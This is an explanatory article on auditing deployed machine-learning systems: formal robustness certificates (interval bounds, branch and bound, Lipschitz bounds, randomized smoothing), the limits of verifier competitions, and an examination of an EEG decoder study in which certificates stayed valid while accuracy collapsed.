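# Auditing Deployed Machine-Learning Systems for Operational Safety Beyond Formal Verification

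## Formal guarantees, deployed systems and audits

A formal guarantee for a machine-learning model is a mathematical proof that the model's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. An operational audit is a documented examination of whether the deployed system, with its sensors, software, users and surroundings, does its task safely. A model with a valid proof can still contribute to harm in an aircraft, a car or a hospital ward, because the proof covers only the specified property and inputs.

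An imagined neural network that advises airline pilots on cruising altitude will illustrate the terms. It takes in the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the forecast winds, and displays a recommended level; the pilots decide whether to climb. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes a similar real case, in which Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker and Cofer's employer, replaced a computationally heavy algorithm for recommending cruise levels with a compact network and agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the evidence that would show compliance.

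### Behaviour that comes from data

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the behaviour down. A rule such as "above 70 tonnes, in air more than 10 degrees warmer than standard, recommend nothing higher than 35,000 feet" becomes a line or two of code that a reviewer can read. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, with no such line to read. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Developers collect n examples, each an input x with a desired output y, and a training algorithm sets the weights from them. If f is the network and L measures the error on one example, training adjusts the weights to minimise the average error, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour through such training.

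The average in the formula affects safety. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to sacrifice performance on rare cases for a low overall error rate. In the altitude adviser's training data, thousands of ordinary flights can outweigh a handful of flights by heavy aircraft on hot days, which are the dangerous cases.

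Classical software assurance has no good way to find such a weakness. In aviation, it is based on a standard called DO-178C, which relies on traceability and coverage, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. For traceability, developers link every requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. For coverage, they check that each requirement has a test, then measure which parts of the code the tests never reached, since that code may do something nobody asked for. According to Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *Utility Of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, the combination gives confidence about what software does and does not do, though even complete traceability and coverage do not guarantee error-free code.

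Traceability fails first, because an engineer can print every weight in the altitude adviser, but no weight or group of weights represents the 35,000-foot rule. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) write in *AFE 87* that the extracted weights and connections do not describe the intended behaviour, and that it may be impossible to trace from the network back to its requirements.

Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. The code that runs a network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, which are the same whether its weights produce good advice or bad. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input also exercises all of the neurons to some degree, so a single test case gives full neuron coverage. A test on one flight from London to Rome could therefore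 give the altitude adviser full coverage. Researchers have tried a stricter measure, which counts a neuron as covered only if some test activates it. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports that test suites that activate every neuron are easy to find, and that a network that has passed one can still fail on trivial adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

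How poorly existing standards fit neural networks depends on how critical the software is. Aviation grades software by design assurance level, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no safety effect. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that the objectives a network cannot meet do not apply at level D, so existing standards can accommodate a network if its developers train it before release and then freeze it. The network's weights are just as opaque at this level, but the standards require less insight into them. The Collins function is at level D because the pilot stays in charge.

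Industry bodies recognised all this some years ago. Redman and colleagues, writing for a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, judged the existing guidance necessary but insufficient. In 2021 two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, issued a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which compares the current aerospace standards with the way developers build learned components. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported that the statement found those standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. At a 2026 conference Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described their successor as under development.

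The trouble with weights and coverage stems from the lack of a functional specification, which engineers would write for a conventional component. The National Academies observe that training examples take its place in a learned component, and that they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model's output varies smoothly between examples. If the right altitude for an aircraft is 38,000 feet at 60 tonnes and 36,000 feet at 66 tonnes, engineers expect something in between at 63 tonnes, but ordinary training does not enforce this. Redman and colleagues concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, since it may be incomplete and may not represent the inputs the system will receive.

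### The terms, applied to the altitude adviser

A proof therefore has to start from a **specification**, a written statement of what the system must do or never do, rather than from examples. One clause for the altitude adviser might forbid it from recommending a level above the highest one the aircraft can safely hold at the current weight and temperature.

A **certificate** is a proof, produced by formal verification, that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. If f is the model, X the set and P the property, the certificate establishes that P(x, f(x)) holds for all x in X. Suppose X contains every weight from 50 to 75 tonnes, every air temperature from −70 to −30 °C and every wind up to 200 knots. A certificate can then establish that the recommendation respects the limit for all of these combinations, which are too many to test individually, but it does not cover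 a weight of 76 tonnes, which is outside X.

Much of the research on certificates concerns robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the output. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the usual form: for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′). Here d is the distance between two inputs, and ε, the perturbation budget, limits the size of the change. No useful model can satisfy this everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two outputs. The altitude adviser, for example, switches from 37,000 to 35,000 feet at a particular weight, so near that weight a few extra kilograms of fuel can harmlessly change its output. Researchers therefore usually choose one input and prove the property only for inputs near it.

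A verifier is the program that attempts the proof, and it returns true, false or unknown. A **sound** verifier never returns true for a false property, and a **complete** verifier proves every true property. If the altitude adviser recommends an excessive level for even one combination of weight and wind, an unsound verifier may still pass it, but a sound one will not. If no such combination exists, a sound but incomplete verifier may still return unknown, which leaves the engineers without a certificate for a network that satisfies the property.

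The remaining terms concern the flight more than the network. The **operating domain**, often called the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. Here, those conditions are one type of aircraft, in cruise, with a wind forecast less than six hours old. A **hazard** is a system state that can lead to harm, and engineers describe it at the level of the task. For example, the aircraft might be flying so high that little margin remains between its lowest and highest safe speeds, without the crew noticing. A hazard does not always lead to an accident, and in smooth air such a flight may well end without incident.

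In a **stress test**, testers choose difficult conditions that the system could meet in service and set a pass criterion before running it. For example, they might replay 500 recorded flights with a twelve-hour-old wind forecast and require the installed system to flag the stale forecast every time. An **assurance case**, or safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim might be that trained crews can safely use the altitude adviser on this type of aircraft. The narrower claims supporting it might be that the network's recommendations stay within the altitude limit (supported by the certificate), that the system catches stale forecasts (the stress test), and that pilots notice a bad recommendation (simulator sessions with real crews). A sceptical reader can then challenge each claim separately.

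### Proving, testing, monitoring and auditing

People use "verification" loosely for several activities whose results support quite different conclusions.

Formal verification determines whether the network, as a mathematical object, has a property for all inputs in a set, without involving an aircraft. The engineers who build the rest of the system rely on the result. For example, if a network is certified not to recommend an altitude above the limit, and that same network is the one on board, the display software does not need to handle such a recommendation.

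Testing shows what a system did in particular cases, and any broader claim is an inference from those cases. The people who decide on release rely on testing, so they have reason to care who chose the cases. The National Academies recommend a separate team that specifies and collects its own data. Their example of a flaw that shared data can hide is a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs but depended on snow in the background. Test photographs from the same source would have had the same snow.

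A runtime monitor checks for problems while the system is operating, and raises an alarm or hands over to a fallback when it detects one. Pilots rely on it directly. Monitors are attractive because, as Redman and colleagues explain, developers can build the monitor and the fallback under existing standards even when the function they guard is a neural network. For the altitude adviser, a few lines of ordinary code could compare each recommendation with the limit in the flight manual and blank the display if the recommendation is too high. Few tasks allow such a simple check. A car that must recognise fog to determine that it has left its operating domain may need a learned component in its monitor, and the monitor then makes errors of its own.

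In an audit, someone able to report failure examines whether the evidence as a whole justifies using the system for its task. Regulators, airlines and passengers rely on the findings. An auditor of the altitude adviser would want to know whether the certificate applies to the installed version, whether the test flights resemble the airline's routes, and whether the alarm sounds so often that crews have started to ignore it. Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that they built the system correctly, from validation, which establishes that they built the right system. An audit has to cover both, whereas a certificate covers only verification.

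### How much of the safety claim a proof should carry

Engineers disagree about how much weight a proof deserves. The proof-first position is that safety claims should rest on proof wherever someone can state and prove the property, with tests filling the gaps. Its supporters argue that no finite set of tests can cover every operating condition, and that a network can fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it handled correctly. Redman and colleagues come close to this position. They accepted Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument that testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence that safety-critical software needs, and they called for methods that give formal guarantees. They pointed to successful proofs about a collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden neurons and thought that such techniques might one day form a basis for certification. But they also reported that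 image-processing networks were far too large for the technique behind those proofs, and they recommended monitors in the meantime.

On the mixed-evidence position, a proof is one piece of evidence among several. *Safety* argues that safety is a property of the whole system in its environment, and that making one part more reliable need not make the whole safer. In an example the chapter takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse, so a relief valve on a thinner tank can be the better protection. The chapter holds that even with formal proofs, accidents can still result from wrong assumptions about the environment, incomplete requirements and behaviour outside the formal model. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan find it unclear which safety claim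 a proof of robustness around single points would support, since nobody can predict all future inputs.

The National Academies' account of the field in 2025 favours combining different kinds of evidence, at least for large networks. Formal methods certify robustness only against highly restricted classes of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification "is forced to rely on testing". Testing is also limited, because some of its assumptions, such as that known novelties resemble future ones, cannot be checked before deployment. But the Academies' evidence comes mostly from computer vision, so it is a weaker argument against formal proof for a small network with a handful of numerical inputs. Khlaaf and Ryan see promise in formal proof for that kind of system, one so well specified that programmers could have written it by hand. The altitude adviser meets this description,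 but a pedestrian detector does not, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian.

The disagreement remains even for the altitude adviser, as a typing error can show. Suppose the crew enters 60 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 70. The network recommends a level that is correct for 60 tonnes, so the certificate still holds, but the aircraft climbs too high. A defender of proof can reasonably reply that the engineers should have modelled the data entry too and proved something about the larger system. But every model leaves something out, and somebody has to justify what lies outside it by other means. The mixed-evidence position covers more but is less rigorous. Critics of assurance cases, whose objections *Safety* also records, point out that developers and evaluators end up negotiating how much evidence is enough, that evaluators tend to accept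 what they are shown, and that readers can mistake the finished argument for a proof.

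## How a certificate for a neural network is computed

A verifier cannot run the altitude adviser's network on every input in the specified set, so it calculates with ranges of inputs instead. It works through the network layer by layer until it has a range that must contain every possible output. If the specification allows everything in that range, the property holds.

### Interval bounds

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, is easy to do by hand on a network with two inputs and two neurons. Let x₁ lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = h₂ − h₁. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that turns negative sums into zero.

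The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7]. In the same way, h₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7]. Subtracting the largest h₁ from the smallest h₂ gives a lower bound on y of 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and subtracting the smallest h₁ from the largest h₂ gives an upper bound of 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. The interval method therefore puts y in [0.6, 1.4].

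The true range is narrower. Both sums are positive for all of these inputs, so ReLU changes nothing, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The interval method gives a wider range because it bounds each neuron separately, even though the same x₁ feeds both. For y to fall to 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other.

Suppose the specification requires y to stay above 0.7. Every input in the set meets this requirement, but the verifier has established only that y is at least 0.6, so it returns unknown. The method is incomplete because it can fail to prove a property that holds. It is still sound, because its ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. In a deep network the excess width tends to build up, since each layer starts from a range that is already too wide.

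Tighter methods track how each neuron's value depends on the inputs. In linear bound propagation, the verifier keeps two linear expressions for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound on its value. In the example, both expressions are exact, so x₁ cancels out and the verifier gets [0.8, 1.2] directly.

The verifier approximates a neuron's output when the neuron's sum, s, can be either negative or positive. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call such a neuron unstable. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, so no straight line can follow it. If s runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier uses the line u(s − l)/(u − l) as an upper bound and αs as a lower bound, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For s between −2 and 2, the upper line is s/2 + 1, which allows an output of up to 1 at s = 0, although the true output there is 0. Ladner, Kaulen and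 colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts each neuron's α to make the final bounds as tight as it can.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem and try again on the parts. In the example, splitting the range of x₁ at 1.0 raises the interval method's lower bound on y from 0.6 to 0.7 in both halves, which is still not enough to prove that y is above 0.7. Splitting each half again raises the bound to 0.75 in all four quarters. This completes the proof, because the quarters together cover the original set.

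The choice of which input to split matters a good deal. If the verifier had split x₂ in half instead, the part with x₂ between 0.4 and 0.5 would still have had a lower bound of 0.6. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a rule that roughly estimates how much splitting each input would improve the bounds, then picks the input with the largest estimated improvement.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. The verifier bounds a part, sets it aside if the bounds prove the property there, stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits the part further. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them, but even a small colour image has 3,072 input numbers. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers usually split on the neurons instead. They take one unstable neuron and treat two cases separately. In the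 first, its sum is at least zero and ReLU passes it on. In the second, its sum is at most zero and ReLU outputs 0. ReLU is linear in each case, so once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, only linear constraints remain. Standard solvers handle these exactly, which makes the method complete, given enough time.

Engineers can also write both cases into one problem and give it to a general-purpose solver. For a neuron with sum s, output z and bounds l and u, the encoding adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ and z ≤ s − l(1 − δ). Setting δ to 0 forces z to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces z to equal s. The engineers then add the opposite of the property they want, such as "y is at most 0.7", and run the solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

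With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds rule out most of these cases in large groups, so much research goes into tightening the bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) speeds up α,β-CROWN by removing regions that need no further search. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this cuts running time by over 50% when proving that a learned controller is stable.

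### Why exact verification is NP-complete

No refinement of branch and bound is likely to make it fast in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks, which means deciding whether any input violates the property, is NP-complete (recounted in *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a fast method for always finding a counterexample, or showing that there is none, would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

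One member of that family is 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause holds. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", for example "a or b or not c". Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of test problems made by turning such formulas into neural networks, and the construction shows why verification must be at least as hard as 3-SAT.

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check the clause above. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for all the others. One output of the network is 1 minus the sum of such neurons, one for each clause, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is broken. Inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, could also bring this output to 1, so a second output detects them. It adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the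 variables, which is zero when every x is 0 or 1 and positive when any x is in between. The first output can therefore be at least 1 while the second is at most 0 exactly when some assignment makes the original formula true. The network needs only one hidden layer, and its size grows in proportion to the formula's.

A complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and most computer scientists believe that no such program exists. This result concerns the worst case, and Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that such hardness does not make a problem intractable in practice. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for the switch-and-constraint problems above between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. The networks that engineers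 want to verify may also be much easier than ones built to encode logic puzzles. Nobody can promise in advance that a particular network will be easy, so a project that depends on a certificate has to allow for the verifier returning "unknown".

### Lipschitz bounds and the margin

Another approach avoids the search by limiting how sensitive the network is. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs, the distance between the outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. So if an input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most Lε. For example, if L = 20 and ε = 0.25, the output moves by at most 5.

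A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so its prediction changes when another score overtakes the winner. Certifying a prediction therefore requires comparing the bound on the output's movement with the margin M, the winning score minus the runner-up. The prediction is certified only if M > √2·Lε, which here means a margin above about 7.1. The factor √2 is needed because the bound of 5 applies to the length of the whole output vector's movement, and in the worst case the winning score falls while the runner-up rises. If each moves by 5/√2, or about 3.5, the total movement is exactly 5 and the gap closes by about 7.1. With a margin of 6, the certified radius M/(√2·L) is only 0.21, which is smaller than ε. Brau and colleagues give the general form of this result. The factor √2 applies to Euclidean distance, and other distance measures need a different factor.

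Finding an L small enough to be useful is difficult. A chain of layers has a constant no larger than the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constant of a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. For ten layers that can each double a distance, the product is 1,024, and the required margin at ε = 0.25 rises to about 362. The true constant may be far lower, because the layers seldom all stretch in the same direction, but computing it exactly is hard.

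Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so that L is at most 1 by design and the required margin at ε = 0.25 is only 0.35. Some add a training penalty that pushes the weight matrices towards ones that preserve distances, though this satisfies the constraint only approximately. Others compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that cannot produce a matrix that increases distances, or restrict each training step so that the weights never leave the permitted set. Developers also have to train for large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins gives certificates that are correct but almost useless. One common training objective penalises an example by √2·Lε − M whenever that number is positive.

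Once such a network exists, computing a certificate takes a single run, because the margin can be read from the output. The method is therefore fast enough to use on every input in operation, unlike any complete verifier on a network of practical size. But it constrains the network's design and does not suit the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their sensitivity grows with the size of the input and has no overall limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks, even among versions redesigned to have such a limit.

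### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around any existing neural network classifier, without knowledge of the network's internals. To classify an input, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the original network on the noisy copies and returns the class with the most votes. Averaging over the noise smooths the original network's sharp boundaries, so the vote shares change only gradually as the input shifts.

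Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases. The formula works because moving the input by a distance d shifts each position by at most d/σ. The winner's position may drop while the runner-up's rises, so they can meet only after the input has moved σ times half the gap between them. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

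The guarantee is statistical because engineers cannot compute pA exactly for a large network and must estimate it from a finite number of votes. Suppose the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class. If pA were below 0.9931, the chance of a unanimous vote would be less than 0.1%, so 0.9931 is the highest lower bound on pA that the engineers can claim with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5 and pB set to 1 − pA, this gives a radius of 1.23. Ten thousand unanimous votes would raise the radius only to 1.60 and require ten times as much computation.

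The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. If a manufacturer certifies the smoothed version but installs the original network without the voting to save time, the certificate does not cover the installed system. Keeping the voting means running the network many times for each prediction. More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides detail that the network needs to predict correctly.

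### What current tools can handle

The best public measure of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing for answering "unknown" or timing out. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

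In the main track in 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in second place, settled 2,437, and the lowest total was 1,101. The best tool on each benchmark gets full marks however many instances it fails to settle, so the official scores don't show the share of properties solved. That share would also depend on who picked the instances. For example, the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, removed the images that a basic bounding method could already verify.

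α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when the main track had grown to 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a newcomer that its team built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The range of networks in that track is wide, as a selection from Ladner and colleagues shows.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Time limit per property |
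|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | About 2 minutes |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| ViT | Image classification by a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 | Image classification | 138 million | About 150,000 | 20 minutes on average |

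The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its benchmark has only 18 properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The ViT networks are tiny because their proposers cut them down to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and their properties allow each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements through an indoor scene on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A general-purpose language model, with billions of parameters and full-sized attention layers, is far outside this range.

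Verifiers also contain bugs. In 2025 the organisers counted five answers from NeuralSAT and two from CORA, another leading tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though rounding differences between machines complicate such counts. SobolBox, which samples inputs and does not claim to be sound, had 55. One benchmark now consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof there has almost certainly made a mistake. Kaulen and colleagues set a longer-term goal for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Today, an auditor usually has to trust the tool that produced the certificate.

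Networks designed for certification can be much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. The usual measure for such models is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given ε. Hu and colleagues report the best results so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a gain of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models on the much harder ImageNet at ε = 1. This radius is small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 1/255. Concentrated on one colour value of one pixel, it could change that value from its minimum to its maximum.

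### What a certificate literally states

A typical certificate applies to a network with specific weights and a single image x. It states that the network gives every image within Euclidean distance 0.25 of x the same class as x. A certificate from branch and bound may instead cover a box of inputs, such as the ranges of weight and temperature given to the altitude adviser, and state a limit on a numerical output rather than a class. A certificate from randomized smoothing applies to the voting classifier and is stated with 99.9% confidence. A certified accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.25 means that 60% of the test images are both classified correctly and certified at that distance.

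Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate for a single image establishes only that the prediction is stable, because checking whether it is correct would require the true answer, which nobody has when the system is running. If a network reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 with a large enough margin, the certificate is valid and guarantees that the network will also read every slightly altered picture of that sign as 80.

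## When the proved property is not the hazard

The certificate for the misread speed sign proves only that the reading is stable, which does not protect people crossing the road. Other certificates prove a sensible property for the wrong inputs. They cover tiny changes to stored test images but not the fog a car may encounter. In both cases, the system can still hurt someone even though the proof is valid.

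### An audit of brain-signal decoders

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports an experiment in which a certificate stayed valid while the task failed. The July 2026 preprint concerns brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for devices such as wheelchairs. A decoder must use signals from scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) to identify which of four movements the user is imagining.

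Bindra used public recordings of nine people, fitting three types of decoder on their official training sessions and testing them on the same people's separate evaluation sessions. EEGNet is a small neural network with 2,484 trainable parameters. CSP+LDA, a classical method, combines the electrodes into a few signals whose strength differs between the movements, then separates the classes with linear boundaries. FBCSP+LDA does the same in eight frequency bands. Average accuracy was 59.4% for EEGNet, 58.6% for CSP+LDA and 61.7% for FBCSP+LDA, compared with 25% for guessing.

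For EEGNet, Bindra computed a Lipschitz constant L by multiplying bounds for each layer, then checked that an input change of size ε never moved the output by more than Lε. EEGNet passed for all nine people at every ε. Bindra then attacked all three decoders with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD alters a recording in 40 small steps, each chosen to increase the decoder's error, and keeps the total change within ε. The table gives the mean accuracy after the attack, calculated from the drops in the paper.

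| ε | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA | EEGNet's output-movement check | EEGNet answers certified by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 61.7% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 52.1% | 56.4% | Passed | None |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | 45.3% | 52.3% | Passed | None |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 25.1% | 37.3% | Passed | None |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 6.8% | 18.3% | Passed | None |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% | Passed | None |

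At ε = 0.25, EEGNet lost 25.7 percentage points. With larger budgets, all three decoders did worse than guessing, because the attack steers them towards wrong answers.

Bindra also disturbed the recordings in ways that require no attacker. Strong noise in the high-beta band, a range of fast brain rhythms, lowered EEGNet's score by 31.9 points and left it barely better than guessing. Halving the signal's amplitude lowered the score by 29.6 points. Channel dropout, which simulates electrodes losing contact, reduced it by 28.7 points at a severity of 0.5 and still by 15.6 points at 0.1. Shifting the signal in time had little effect. A loose electrode is much more likely in a user's home than an optimised attack, so these results are more relevant to everyday safety than the PGD figures.

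Bindra trained decoders on shuffled labels as a null control, to rule out a flaw in the data or the code. These decoders were 21.8% accurate on undisturbed signals, close to chance, which suggests that the real decoders had learned something about the imagined movements.

Two further audits looked for problems that no robustness certificate addresses. The first examined how much of the original signal survives inside the network. When Bindra trained the network to reconstruct the signal as well as classify it, the error in the waveform fell but the error in the frequency spectrum rose. Adding a training objective for the spectrum lowered the spectral error but eliminated the improvement in the waveform. The second audit, on privacy, found that a network trained only to recognise emotions had kept enough personal information for a simple classifier to identify which of 15 people a recording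 came from 48.1% of the time, against 6.7% for guessing. Shuffling the identities reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Bindra ran the privacy test with only three random seeds and treats the result as an indication.

### What the passed check established

No decoder can fail the output-movement check if L is a correct Lipschitz constant, because the output then moves by at most Lε by definition. A failure would only have revealed a mistake in calculating L. A decoder that got every command wrong would also have passed, so the certificate is not evidence of safety.

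A wheelchair turns the wrong way when the wrong movement gets the highest score, so the relevant certificate is the one based on the margin, which Bindra also computed. No answer qualified at any nonzero budget, even 0.05. An engineer who had asked for this certificate would have had no grounds for calling the decoder robust.

The abstract's statement that certificates "can pass while task accuracy collapses" is therefore true but narrower than it sounds. The certificates only bound how far the output moves, and reading that bound as a safety claim is a mistake. Bindra's experiment includes no case where a proof about the decoder's decisions held while those decisions changed.

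Bindra acknowledges that L is loose and that tighter local estimates might certify some answers. But under attack at ε = 0.25, EEGNet answered correctly on only 33.7% of the recordings, so even a perfect verifier using the same distance measure could certify no more than that.

Bindra does not say which distance measure the attack used, so the budgets are hard to interpret. The signals are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 0.25 in every reading would be sizeable, but a Euclidean distance of 0.25 spread over thousands of readings would be tiny. Bindra also calls the gap independent of architecture, but computed no certificates for the two classical decoders, and their results show only that they are fragile too.

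The non-adversarial tests have a different weakness because Bindra added the noise and dropouts after filtering and standardising the signals. In a real device, a loose electrode disturbs the signal before those steps, which might then reduce the damage or spread it to other channels. The study is also small, has a single author, and uses decoders that get about 40% of undisturbed recordings wrong. Nobody in it controlled an actual device. It is good evidence that these decoders are fragile, but it tells us little about how often an interface in use would fail.

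People can also misread certificates about decisions. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people often mistake the certified radius for the distance to the nearest attack. If someone has already altered a 30 km/h sign so that the network reads 80, the altered picture can itself receive a certificate. Their extreme example is a useless classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34.

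Kwiatkowska and Zhang exclude such cases by including the true label in their definition of robustness, but a moving car has no such label. Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead companies to neglect other defences, which is plausible, but they have not measured whether companies do this.

### Inputs outside the certified set

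For images, the certified set is usually a ball, meaning all the pictures within distance ε of one stored picture. Ten thousand test pictures give at most ten thousand balls, and most images from a camera on the road will lie outside all of them. Khlaaf and Ryan also call the neighbourhoods that researchers use arbitrary, and it is hard to see what fact about roads would justify a radius of 0.25.

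Certificates for test images guarantee nothing about the next image the camera captures. If the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see, the share that is certified estimates the share of future images that could be, but this estimate has all the weaknesses of testing. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this particular problem because they can certify each new image as it arrives.

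The shape of the ball is a bigger problem, because the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much a scene has changed. If a cloud moves away and every value in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels rises by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly anyone would notice. Yet the new picture is at a distance of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, from the old one, more than twice the radius of 0.25. Halving the amplitude of Bindra's standardised signals also changes a typical reading by about 0.5, well over a budget of 0.25.

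Using a larger ball does not solve the problem. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a ball big enough to contain the view from a slightly turned camera also contains many images that no camera would produce. The verifier has to prove the property for all of them, and its bounds become too loose to prove anything. Images with lens flare or snow are even further from the original, so the ball would have to be larger still to contain them.

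### Widening the specification

Verification researchers reply that the mathematics does not require the set of inputs to be a ball. They can put a component in front of the network that takes a few physical quantities, such as a camera angle, and outputs the resulting image. The verifier then searches ranges of those quantities.

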